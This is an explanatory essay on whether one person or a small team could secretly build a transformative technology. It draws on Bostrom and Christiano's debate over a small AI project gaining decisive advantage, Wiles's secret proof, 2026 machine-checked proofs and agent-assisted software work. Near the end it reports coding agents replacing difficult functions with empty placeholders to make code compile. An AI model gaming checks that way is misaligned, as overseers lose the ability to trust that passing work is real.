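# Could one person or a small team build a world-changing technology in secret?

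## What the question asks

The question is whether one person or a handful of people could build a technology that changes or endangers the world without others noticing. People have long asked this about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and more recently about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The answer depends largely on whether building the technology is more like proving Fermat's Last Theorem or building the first atomic bomb. Andrew Wiles, a mathematician at Princeton University, spent seven years proving the theorem, alone and in secret in his attic, according to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015). The bomb took the Manhattan Project, a wartime United States government programme that employed at least 100,000 people. The answer matters for policy because export licences, inspections, treaties and the regulation of companies all work best against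 a builder large enough to notice.

A lone actor is one person working without an organisation's backing. A small team is a group of up to about ten people with private means, which rules out companies and state programmes even where the core group is tiny. A transformative technology is one whose use could change or endanger the world, such as a weapon of mass destruction or an AI that outperforms people at most work. These definitions are imprecise. Someone who works on a private project in the evenings still depends on an employer's salary, and the cut-off of ten people is chosen for convenience.

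### Capability and concealment

The question has two parts, whether so few people could build such a technology and whether they could hide it. Evidence on one part is often poor evidence on the other. A group may have everything it needs to succeed but leave so many traces that a supplier or an intelligence agency finds it. Another group may stay hidden for years because it never gets anywhere, which does not show that a successful project could have stayed hidden.

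The two aims also conflict. Adding people shortens the work, but anyone who joins might talk about it or quit in anger. Buying little and working slowly keeps a project quiet but delays it by years. A project's footprint is the set of traces it leaves in the world, such as buildings, power use, purchases and staff, and much of it comes from things the project needs.

| Input | What it covers | Trace it tends to leave |
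|---|---|---|
| Idea | Knowing what to build and why it should work | Almost none, unless someone publishes or talks |
| Labour | Hours of competent work | People who know about the project |
| Materials | Substances and equipment | Purchases, deliveries, premises |
| Practical skill | Ability that comes from doing the work | A career, a training, contacts in the field |
| Compute | Computing power to train or run an AI system | Chips, electricity use, accounts with cloud providers |
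| Money | The means to pay for the rest | Bank records, investors |
| Time | The years before the builder gives up or a rival gets there | None of its own, but longer exposure for all the others |

Part of practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and from other practitioners and which written instructions do not convey.

Most projects have one input that is much harder to get than the others. This scarce input determines who can carry out the project, because having more of everything else doesn't make up for lacking it. Someone with a sound bomb design, a fortune and twenty free years still can't build a nuclear bomb without the nuclear material. Inputs can only partly replace one another. Money buys labour and compute on the open market, but it buys practical skill mostly by hiring people who have it, so a lone actor would no longer be working alone. Some materials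 have no open market at all. A claim that a new tool puts a dangerous technology within anyone's reach therefore depends on whether the tool makes the scarce input easier to get, since more of the plentiful inputs would change little.

### First builders and followers

The scarce input can differ between a technology's first builder and a follower, who repeats the work once people know that it can be done. The first builder has to spend resources on approaches that fail, without knowing whether any will succeed. A follower already knows that success is possible, and often starts with much more than that.

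In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared how far the second superpower trailed the first in six technology races of the twentieth century. The gap was roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 months for the fusion bomb and 60 months for missels that carry several independently aimed warheads. For satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, it was four months or less. Espionage and public information helped the laggards in many cases, and Bostrom adds that just showing a technology is feasible can encourage others to develop it independently. But the competitors in these races were states of comparable size. North Korea, the last country in his table to get the fission bomb, did so in 2006, 61 years after the United States. Because all of these developers were states, the figures give no estimate of how long a small team would need, or whether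 it would succeed at all.

If an invention is mostly an idea, other people may discover it independently even if its inventors keep it secret. Bostrom's example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics published two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency had known them since the early 1970s and kept them secret.

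In AI, followers also pay less. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing in 2019 to train GPT-2, an early language model. In a note that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score on a composite of 22 tests for about $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. *Is the cat out of the bag*, an essay that grew out of an April 2025 memo to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, ranks cheaper compute third among the things that help followers. Theft, leaks or deliberate release of trained models and training methods come first, followed by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Published details, conference gossip and staff who change employers rank lower. The order is a rough judgement, not based on measurement. The essay estimates that others can reproduce a result "as soon as you can outlay comparable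 capital", or sooner. If that is right, a rich company's lead is unlikely to last, but a small team would still have to wait until the price had fallen very far, unless somebody stole or published the finished model.

A simple model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, shows why the largest spenders tend to be first builders all the same. They write the performance *p* of an AI system as

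*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money that a developer invests in compute, *f*ₕ converts the money into a number of computer operations, and *f*ₐ converts the operations into performance. Better hardware raises *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, so the same money buys more performance each year. One consequence is an access effect: any given level of performance gets cheaper, and more people can reach it. The other is a performance effect: every budget, including the biggest, now reaches further than before. If everyone shares in the improvements, small developers arrive at each level after the large ones have moved past it. The exception is a task with a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has almost nowhere left to go and others catch up. The model is conceptual, and its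 authors make no claim about how steep the curves are.

### Bostrom's small project

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the usual starting point for the AI version of the question. Its main subject is whether one project could get far enough ahead of all others to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom also considers how large such a project would be. He thinks some routes to superhuman intelligence would need a large project under any assumptions, such as copying a human brain into software, which would take many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. He is much less sure about AI proper, which might require a very large research programme or only a small group, and on page 83 he declines to exclude even a "lone hacker".

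Bostrom reasons that researchers around the world accumulate insights and algorithms over decades and publish most of them, until the public stock may lack only one critical idea. Whoever has that idea can combine it with the published work to build a working system, having contributed only a small fraction of what went into it. (Wiles, too, relied heavily on mathematicians who had worked on the same problem before him, according to Science News' *Groups, Graphs, and Erdös Numbers*.) In Bostrom's view, an individual might build a self-improving AI if it turns out to be simple and requires getting only a few basic principles right. A system with many parts that need tuning to one another, or with large amounts of hand-made content, would probably take a larger project. A small project has a better chance of making the final breakthrough when more of the field's earlier progress is openly available.

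In this argument, the idea is the scarce input and nearly everything else is easy to obtain. Bostrom wrote in the same chapter that AI research "requires only a personal computer". That no longer describes how companies build the most capable models. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that a single language model, GPT-3, required at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. The argument can still hold, but only if the missing insight also removes the need for most of the compute. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, discussions of AI risk a decade or two ago commonly pictured a small team whose program goes from unimpressive to superhuman within weeks, on very little hardware.

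Bostrom also separates the people who do the work from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Its scientists and engineers answered to the military, the military answered to the government, and the government answered to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. The number of people who build a technology can therefore differ from the number who have a say over it. In a small team working in secret, the same few people build the technology and control it. A handful of executives or officials can also decide what thousands of employees make. That is a serious problem, but it concerns power inside large organisations, which already have the labour and money that a small team lacks.

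Bostrom thinks the difficulty of detecting projects depends on what the watchers want. To keep track of the leading project, they may only need to watch the several best-resourced ones. Preventing all work outside authorised institutions is much harder, since many small projects and individuals can make at least some progress. He still expects most capable people with a long-standing interest in the subject to be easy enough to identify, because they have published papers, spoken at conferences, posted on forums or taken degrees in well-known departments. A project that its founders mean to keep secret from the outset would be harder to detect (p. 85). An ordinary software company could serve as a front, and only a careful reading of its code would reveal the real purpose. Such reading takes highly skilled people, so an agency could do it for just a few suspects. He adds that officials might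 not look at all if the topic had become taboo or acquired a reputation for hype.

### Christiano's reply

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group on the chapter, includes a short dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano argues that new technologies have usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, through a country or coalition. In his view, a small group with a better technique still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technique is good enough to outweigh the difference in size. The group will also normally earn more by selling or leasing the technology than by keeping it, because a technology becomes more useful as it is deployed more widely. Grace adds that a lone inventor of writing would probably have been wrong to hoard it in a bid for power, however promising it looked as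 a way to speed up all later progress.

Anyone who thinks AI will be different therefore has to explain what is unusual about it, and Christiano takes Bostrom's answer to be an abrupt jump in productivity. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain to outcompete the rest of the world, making its budget as productive as $10 trillion spent elsewhere. He considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

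A commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that the bar was too high, because a project with less than half the world's output could still overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and could steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than the firm was to get away with robbing them. He allowed that a sudden, drastic change in what counts as valuable might leave a company that had 0.01 per cent of the world's resources holding 90 per cent, but he thought this not too likely either. He agreed with Bostrom, however, that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive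 advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, as a well-kept secret could.

Another participant, Joshua Fox, offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples, since each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. The examples are also weak because, as Fox partly conceded, the conquistadors' superior weapons were products of a whole continent's industry rather than something they had developed themselves.

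Christiano's argument is persuasive against the claim that a small team could dominate the world, but it does not bear on whether the team could build the technology or how much harm it could do. To dominate, a group must stay ahead of everybody else's combined efforts. Doing harm mostly doesn't require a lead, since a weapon can kill a great many people even if ten governments own better ones. The access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe is enough to make such harm possible, even while the performance effect keeps the largest developers in front. They suggest that those developers use their lead for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where the attacker's advantage may be so great that a better model does not protect the defender.

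## Problems that need only thought: Andrew Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

for any whole number *n* above 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637 and added that he had a marvellous proof, too long for the margin. Nobody else found a proof for more than 350 years. The only inputs that Wiles needed in quantity were time and specialised knowledge. If a solitary worker can achieve something important in secret anywhere, it should be in a field like this one.

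### How the theorem came within reach

Mathematicians proved the theorem for one exponent after another, eventually using computers to reach exponents of about 4 million, but infinitely many remained. The general proof came through another part of number theory. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation in which *y*² equals a cubic expression in *x*. A modular form is a highly symmetric function. Nobody knew of any connection between the two when, in the 1950s and 1960s, Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular". This means roughly that some modular form carries the same arithmetical information as the curve.

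In the early 1980s Gerhard Frey drew attention to a peculiar elliptic curve that could exist only if Fermat was wrong. Jean-Pierre Serre proved part of what Frey suspected about it, and Ken Ribet proved the rest in the summer of 1986. The argument then ran as follows:

1. Suppose that Fermat was wrong and that some *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy the equation. It is enough to consider prime exponents *n* of 5 or more, since earlier proofs cover 3 and 4 and every other case reduces to these.
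2. Use the numbers to write down Frey's curve, *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ⁿ)(*x* + *b*ⁿ).
3. By Ribet's theorem, this curve is not modular.
4. By the conjecture of Taniyama and Shimura, every elliptic curve is modular, including this one.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the numbers cannot exist.

Only step 4 lacked a proof, and the argument needed it only for "semistable" curves, a large class that includes Frey's. Most specialists, including Ribet, still believed a proof was out of reach. John Coates, who had supervised Wiles's doctorate, considered the conjecture impossible to prove in practice. This pessimism probably helped Wiles keep his secret, because few people had reason to ask who might be working on the problem.

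### Near-secret work from 1986 to 1993

Wiles was 33 when he heard about Ribet's result. He had wanted to prove Fermat's theorem since he was ten but had put the ambition aside. Now the theorem depended on a question about elliptic curves, his own speciality, and a serious mathematician could justify spending years on it. He gave all his research time to the conjecture for more than six years and confided only in his wife. To hide the change, he split work he had already finished into small papers and published them separately, so that colleagues continued to see new results under his name.

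Wiles could keep up this cover with little effort because universities pay professors to think about problems of their own choosing, so his secret project looked like his ordinary work. Princeton paid him a salary, and from 1988 to 1990 he held a Royal Society research professorship at Oxford. By the definition given earlier, he was a lone actor only in a loose sense, since two universities supported work whose purpose they did not know. Someone without such a post would have needed seven years of private income.

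By 1993 Wiles had convinced one knowledgeable colleague that he had a proof. He announced it that June in three lectures at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. Their title, "Modular Forms, Elliptic Curves and Galois Representations", did not mention Fermat. At the end of the third lecture, on 23 June, he said he had proved the conjecture for semistable curves and added, almost as an afterthought, that Fermat's Last Theorem followed.

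### The gap and the repair

Nick Katz, one of the manuscript's referees, sent Wiles a series of questions, and in the late summer of 1993 one of them led Wiles to see that a critical step did not hold. The step put a limit on the size of a certain group, and it relied on an extension of a method by Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach that Wiles had not fully established. Much of the manuscript was new and valuable without this step, but it no longer proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

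Wiles tried to close the gap alone and then with Richard Taylor, a former student. By the end of the year, rumours of a failure had spread, and other mathematicians were pressing him to release the manuscript so that they could try to fix the proof. On 19 September 1994 he was close to giving up. He took a last look at why the Kolyvagin–Flach method failed and realised that an approach using Iwasawa theory, which he had abandoned about three years earlier, would work if he strengthened it with what he had learned since. In October he asked three colleagues to check the new argument and then submitted two papers, one of his own and one written with Taylor. The papers, 129 pages in total, filled the May 1995 issue of the *Annals of Mathematics*.

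### Who supplied what

Much of what Wiles needed was public. Any number theorist could read about the conjecture, Frey's curve, Ribet's theorem, Iwasawa theory and the method of Kolyvagin and Flach. But the work also required tacit knowledge, which Wiles had because he had learned Iwasawa theory from Coates and gone on to prove important results in it.

Wiles's own contribution was a way to prove that curves are modular. It uses two algebraic objects, one describing all the candidates that meet certain conditions and the other describing only those that come from modular forms. Wiles set out to show that the two objects are the same, so that every candidate must come from a modular form. Number theorists have used versions of this method ever since, and four of them, including Taylor, extended it to all elliptic curves in a 2001 paper.

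Wiles had worked on the argument for years and thought it complete, but he needed another specialist's questions to find the fault. It is less clear how much he needed Taylor to repair it. Wiles had the decisive idea, but it came after months of joint work, and their joint paper proves conditions that the corrected step requires. The proof he had at the end of the secret period was therefore flawed. The correct proof took another 15 months, during which the profession knew what he was doing and several people helped.

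### The attempts that failed

Wiles is a favourite example of lone genius partly because he succeeded. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a kind of undertaking by its successes when the failures have dropped out of sight. In 1908 a prize of 100,000 gold marks was offered for a proof of Fermat's theorem, and people produced 621 wrong ones in the first year, according to an announcement about the theorem by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. That count includes only people who thought they had finished, not those who worked quietly for years and then stopped. If Wiles had given up in 1992, he would be remembered as a distinguished number theorist who had a quiet period.

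Eminent mathematicians can also announce proofs that don't hold up. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. His five-page paper depended on a second, unpublished one. In Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said the proof was incorrect or at best far from complete.

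Wiles's case shows that such a project can succeed, but not how often, because nobody knows how many capable people have spent years working in secret on a problem of this size.

### The machine-checked proof of 2026

Since 1995, mathematicians have developed another way to check a proof, using a program called a proof assistant. The program tests every logical step of an argument once someone has written it in a formal language that the program can process. This translation, called formalisation, is laborious because a formal proof has to include all the steps that human readers fill in for themselves. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, told Spektrum, for *Beweisprüfer und KI*, that formalising a single textbook page could take days or weeks, even when the computer already had all the definitions.

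Until recently, machine checking was useless to anyone who wanted to work alone, because it took many people. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked the formalisation community to check one of his proofs because no other human knew the area well enough, and they confirmed it after half a year. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the well-known projects in Lean, the leading proof assistant, required teams of volunteers to fill in details. Terence Tao's fame helped him recruit volunteers for a result of his own. A mathematician who used machine checking to avoid showing a proof to referees would have had to show it to a larger number of volunteers.

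Formalising Fermat's theorem looked like an especially long job. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a former student of Taylor's, began it in 2024 with a five-year public grant of £1 million. He did not expect to find a mistake, and wrote in the slides for a talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, that everyone knows the proof is fine.

In early September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Dozens of copies of the model, working in parallel as agents, wrote 13 million lines of code and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. A few people at the company started the run and wrote the one-line statement of the theorem. After that, they only commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.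 The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others, so that each agent can see what still needs a proof and reuse what the others have done. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, attributes the platform to its members Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen, with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Peng also works at Anthropic.

In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard congratulated the company and explained that the agents had followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, not the modern proof that he was formalising. He also pointed out that their argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and that four mathematicians had already formalised a result that covers the smaller ones.

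Buzzard compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He inspected the roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs and found them harmless. He thought mathematicians learned nothing new about the theorem from the exercise, since he had already put the odds that Wiles was right at 99.9 per cent. The speed impressed him much more. If agents can formalise thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, he expects formalisation to start keeping pace with new research.

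The people directly involved would fit in a small team, but they used a company's resources. The run produced about six billion output tokens, the word fragments a language model writes, from an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, The Next Web estimated the bill at $300,000. That figure is only illustrative, because it leaves out the text the agents read, the failed attempts and the salaries, while the company's own computing costs are lower than its list prices. Willison reports that Anthropic began selling Fable 5.2 in November at $40 per million, which would lower the estimate to $240,000. Buzzard's grant is not a fair comparison either, because he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, but also to contribute to Mathlib, the shared library of Lean proofs,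 and to produce a document that would let people explore the modern proof.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what private people could afford, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The researchers were still experts in the tools, and the theorem already had a known proof.

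### Whether a solitary worker still needs referees

If Wiles had been able to formalise his argument in Lean in 1993, he would have found the gap in private, without Katz's questions, because Lean would not have accepted the incomplete step. Formalising the argument might not have helped him repair it, though. The agents of 2026 translated a proof that specialists had studied for three decades, so when they got stuck on a step, there was good reason to believe it was true. With a new proof, failure to formalise a step may mean that the step is false, or only that nobody has yet found the right way to write it down.

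Two months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked on it with the model for about six weeks, steering the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that he does not yet understand all of it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), groups from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

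Buzzard had posted four questions for judging such a proof eight days earlier, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the statement in question?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that does the checking?

Someone has to answer the first question by reading, though for a famous theorem Mathlib may already contain a statement that many people have examined. Programs can largely answer the middle two. The last is a real concern. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a sham proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, pass as valid. The usual defence is to run the proof through several checkers written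 by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to all share the same bug. The groups that certified Alpöge's proof did this, and two of their checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

In principle, none of this requires a second person. Someone with a formal proof and a powerful computer can run the checkers at home and be more confident in the proof than Wiles could reasonably have been in his in June 1993. Other mathematicians are still needed to accept the result and make it understandable. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires that the proof be published, that at least two years pass and that mathematicians generally accept it. Mathlib's maintainers, who do not accept reviews by AI, cannot add the 13 million lines on Fermat to the library as they stand.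 But a person who wanted to use a result in secret would not need anyone's acceptance and might not need to understand the proof.

Alpöge's case is poor evidence of what an outsider could do, however, because he is an expert number theorist with access to his employer's models. He also asked the company's chief executive whether he could announce the result, because the company was about to sell shares to the public. A closer parallel to Wiles is Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, who worked for almost 12 years on a different proof of the same hypothesis. A newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* says that he used no AI, partly because he did not fully trust a model with his ideas. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, said the concern was that a model might produce a proof without giving due credit. Masullo's worry also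 applies to secrecy. A researcher who uses a model may not need to confide in a colleague, but if the model runs on a company's computers, the work passes through that company's systems.

Masullo's 940-page draft came out on the same day as Alpöge's proof, but he had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. Conrad called the argument credible and said it had no major gaps. Within hours of the release, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft, and Masullo said it was not fit for submission. In the first days, it was still unclear whether the problems were serious.

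### Proofs, machines and software

Wiles's seven years are good evidence that hard intellectual work can stay hidden for a long time, but weak evidence that work on machines and weapons can. A proof needs no special materials, so Wiles had nothing to buy that a supplier could have reported. It also needs no trial runs. Its correctness depends entirely on what is written down, so a careful reader or a program like Lean can establish it. Wiles's first version failed, but correcting it used up no materials. A machine can fail because of a faulty part or an effect that its designer left out, and checking the design on paper can't rule that out. The builder has to run it, see what goes wrong and try again, and each trial takes materials and may be visible to others.

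Wiles also risked only distraction and competition if people found out what he was working on. No law forbade the work and no agency was looking for it. He meant to publish from the start, as nearly every mathematician does, so successful secret proofs eventually become known. A weapon builder might never announce a success, so the public record could omit successes as well as failures.

Software falls between a proof and a machine: it has to run, but unlike a physical device, it can be tested privately on an ordinary computer. In October 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a short paper on Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central issuer, and in January 2009 released a working program. Nobody has established who Nakamoto was, or whether the name stood for one person or several. Like Wiles, Nakamoto relied on public ideas, and the paper cites earlier proposals for digital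 money and for making computers perform demanding calculations.

Bitcoin is a better precedent than Wiles's proof for the claim that an unknown author can build a working technology with worldwide effects, but it is a limited one. A currency that one person runs on one computer is worth nothing, and Bitcoin gained value and influence only as other people ran the program, traded the coins and improved the code. By then anyone could read the code, and the only secret left was who had written the first version. Survivorship bias also applies, since few people remember the digital currencies that never attracted users. A program that could do great harm from a single computer would not depend on other people's cooperation, and Bitcoin is not evidence of how hard it would be to write one.

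## How much work one person can do, with and without AI

Wiles could finish his proof almost alone because it took about eight years of one person's work. One person can do at most about 40 person-years of work in a career. Ten people who spent their whole careers on a project could do 400. A workforce of 100,000, the size of the Manhattan Project's, does that much in one day, assuming 250 working days a year.

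Helpers shorten a task only as far as they can work at the same time. Suppose that a fraction *s* of the work consists of steps that have to wait for one another, and that *n* people can share the rest. The time needed is then

*T* = *W*(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists normally apply to processors, restated for people. If *W* is 40 person-years and a quarter of the work can't be split, one person needs 40 years, ten people need 13 years, and no team of any size can finish in less than 10 years.

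The formula also ignores the time people spend keeping each other informed. Fred Brooks managed a very large software project at IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he pointed out that *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 possible lines of communication and a hundred have 4,950. He concluded that adding staff to a late software project makes it later.

A person working alone avoids these burdens, which helps explain how one programmer can sometimes produce a surprisingly large system. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) recalls writing the first version of Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, by himself in a year, without AI. People now download Bun more than 22 million times a month. But he began by translating part of an existing program line by line, and he built on other people's components, including the JavaScript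 engine from Apple's Safari browser. He also thinks most projects this ambitious end up abandoned.

### Problems that split

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers tested how far strangers could collaborate on research by posting a problem on his blog and inviting anyone with something to say about it to join in. This began the Polymath Project, whose history Hartnett tells in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. The first problem was to improve a theorem about the patterns that appear when someone colours the cells of a grid. Dozens of mathematicians wrote thousands of comments, and after a few months they had a proof. Another 15 Polymath projects followed over the next decade.

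Terence Tao, who took part from the beginning, thought the method suited problems that produce many simpler sub-problems, which people can mostly work on in parallel. A crowd can contribute little to an argument in which every step depends on an insight from the step before. Checking also limited the method, because more contributors made more mistakes and a moderator had to read everything. That work couldn't be split, and it grew with the number of contributors.

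The proof assistant Lean removed much of that burden. In November 2023 Tao asked for volunteers to formalise a proof he had written with three colleagues, and he split it into lemmas of about five lines so that people could contribute small pieces. The group finished in three weeks, and Tao wrote little of the code. In September 2024 he chose a problem because it could be divided in the same way. He took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked, for every pair, whether the first implies the second, which made about 22 million separate questions.

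In a project to map algebraic laws, volunteers with basic scripts settled more than 99 per cent of the questions within days. After a month 238 remained, and at the start of 2025 about 30 did. By the end of March the group had been stuck on the last four for several weeks, and many people had drifted away. The fast start was therefore a poor guide to how much work was left. Four gaps hardly matter in a map of algebraic laws, but a machine missing four parts may not run at all, and those parts are likely to be the ones that adding more people can't supply.

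All these projects also recruited in public. Someone with a secret to keep can't ask the internet for volunteers, however well the problem splits.

### Teams and lone workers in papers and patents

Published research has moved steadily towards teams. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, 2007) counted the people named on 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper went from 1.9 authors to 3.5 in 45 years. Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent. In science and engineering, a team's paper was also 6.3 times as likely as a solo author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. This doesn't prove that teamwork made the papers better, since a promising or well-funded problem may attract more people.

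*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) offers an explanation. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them more dependent on other specialists. Jones found all three effects in United States patent records. Each decade, inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and average team size by about 17 per cent, while inventors became less likely to move between fields. If he is right, a person working alone would lack expertise as well as time, because learning enough for a project that draws on five specialities would take most of a career.

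In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming tested the popular belief in the lone inventor. They compared more than half a million patents by how often later patents cited them. People who worked alone, especially those with no organisation behind them, were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce something of very little value. Singh and Fleming attribute this to teams weeding out bad ideas before pursuing them and having more kinds of experience to combine. Variety in team members' technical backgrounds accounted for part of the advantage.

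The most cited evidence in favour of small groups uses a different measure of success. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one on whether later work built on it alone or also went back to its predecessors:

*D* = (*f* − *b*)/(*f* + *b* + *r*)

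Here *f* is the number of later works that cite the item but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *r* is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means the item displaced earlier work, and a score near −1 means it extended that work. As team size rose from 1 to 50, the average score fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5 per cent most cited, but 72 per cent more likely to write one among the 5 per cent most disruptive.

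Critics have since questioned the index. In *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues noted that databases list many papers with no references, often by mistake. For such a paper *b* and *r* are both zero, so a single citation gives it a perfect score. Holst and colleagues were disputing the claim that science has become less disruptive over time, but the same fault could distort comparisons between solo and team papers if solo papers have incomplete records more often. In *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* (2024), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued that a longer reference list lowers a paper's score regardless of its content, because later authors are then more likely to cite one of its references too.

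Even if the finding by Wu and colleagues holds up, it doesn't contradict Singh and Fleming's. Singh and Fleming count heavily cited patents as breakthroughs, and these can include improvements to existing technology. Together, the studies suggest that one or two people can still open up a subject, while larger teams do more to develop it. This favours a small team much more when the idea is the scarce input than when the team has to turn a known idea into a working device.

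None of these studies measures secret work directly. They count published papers and patents and judge them by citations, which a hidden result can't receive. They also have survivorship bias, because they leave out everyone who gave up before publishing. The number of names on a paper is a rough measure of labour. Wiles was the sole author of his main paper, but it depended on Taylor's help and on referees.

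### One engineer and 64 agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out long tasks on a computer. Agents might let one person or a small team do work that would otherwise require recruiting more people. They may also change how well a group keeps its secrets.

Sumner's second project with Bun is among the best-documented examples. By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, written in the programming language Zig. It had crashes and memory leaks because Zig requires programmers to free memory themselves at the right moment. Rust, another language, frees memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that caused these problems. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate Bun into Rust by hand, and could make no other improvements during that time, so he would never have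 attempted it. In May 2026 he translated it in 11 days using agents running on Claude.

He first spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to translating each Zig pattern into Rust. Agents then traced how long every piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the results in a table. After a trial on three files, the agents began translating all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth fixed them. About 50 such workflows ran over the 11 days, with up to 64 agents active at once.

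None of the code worked when the agents first finished writing it. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow sorted and divided among the agents. The agents then ran Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million individual checks, and worked through the failures. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all platforms.

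Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and changing instructions. Early on, agents that shared a folder overwrote one another's work, so he restricted the commands they could use. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He changed what the reviewers had to reject rather than repair the code himself. The tests missed 19 new faults, which users and developers found and which have since been fixed. Most occurred where code that looks the same in Zig and Rust behaves differently.

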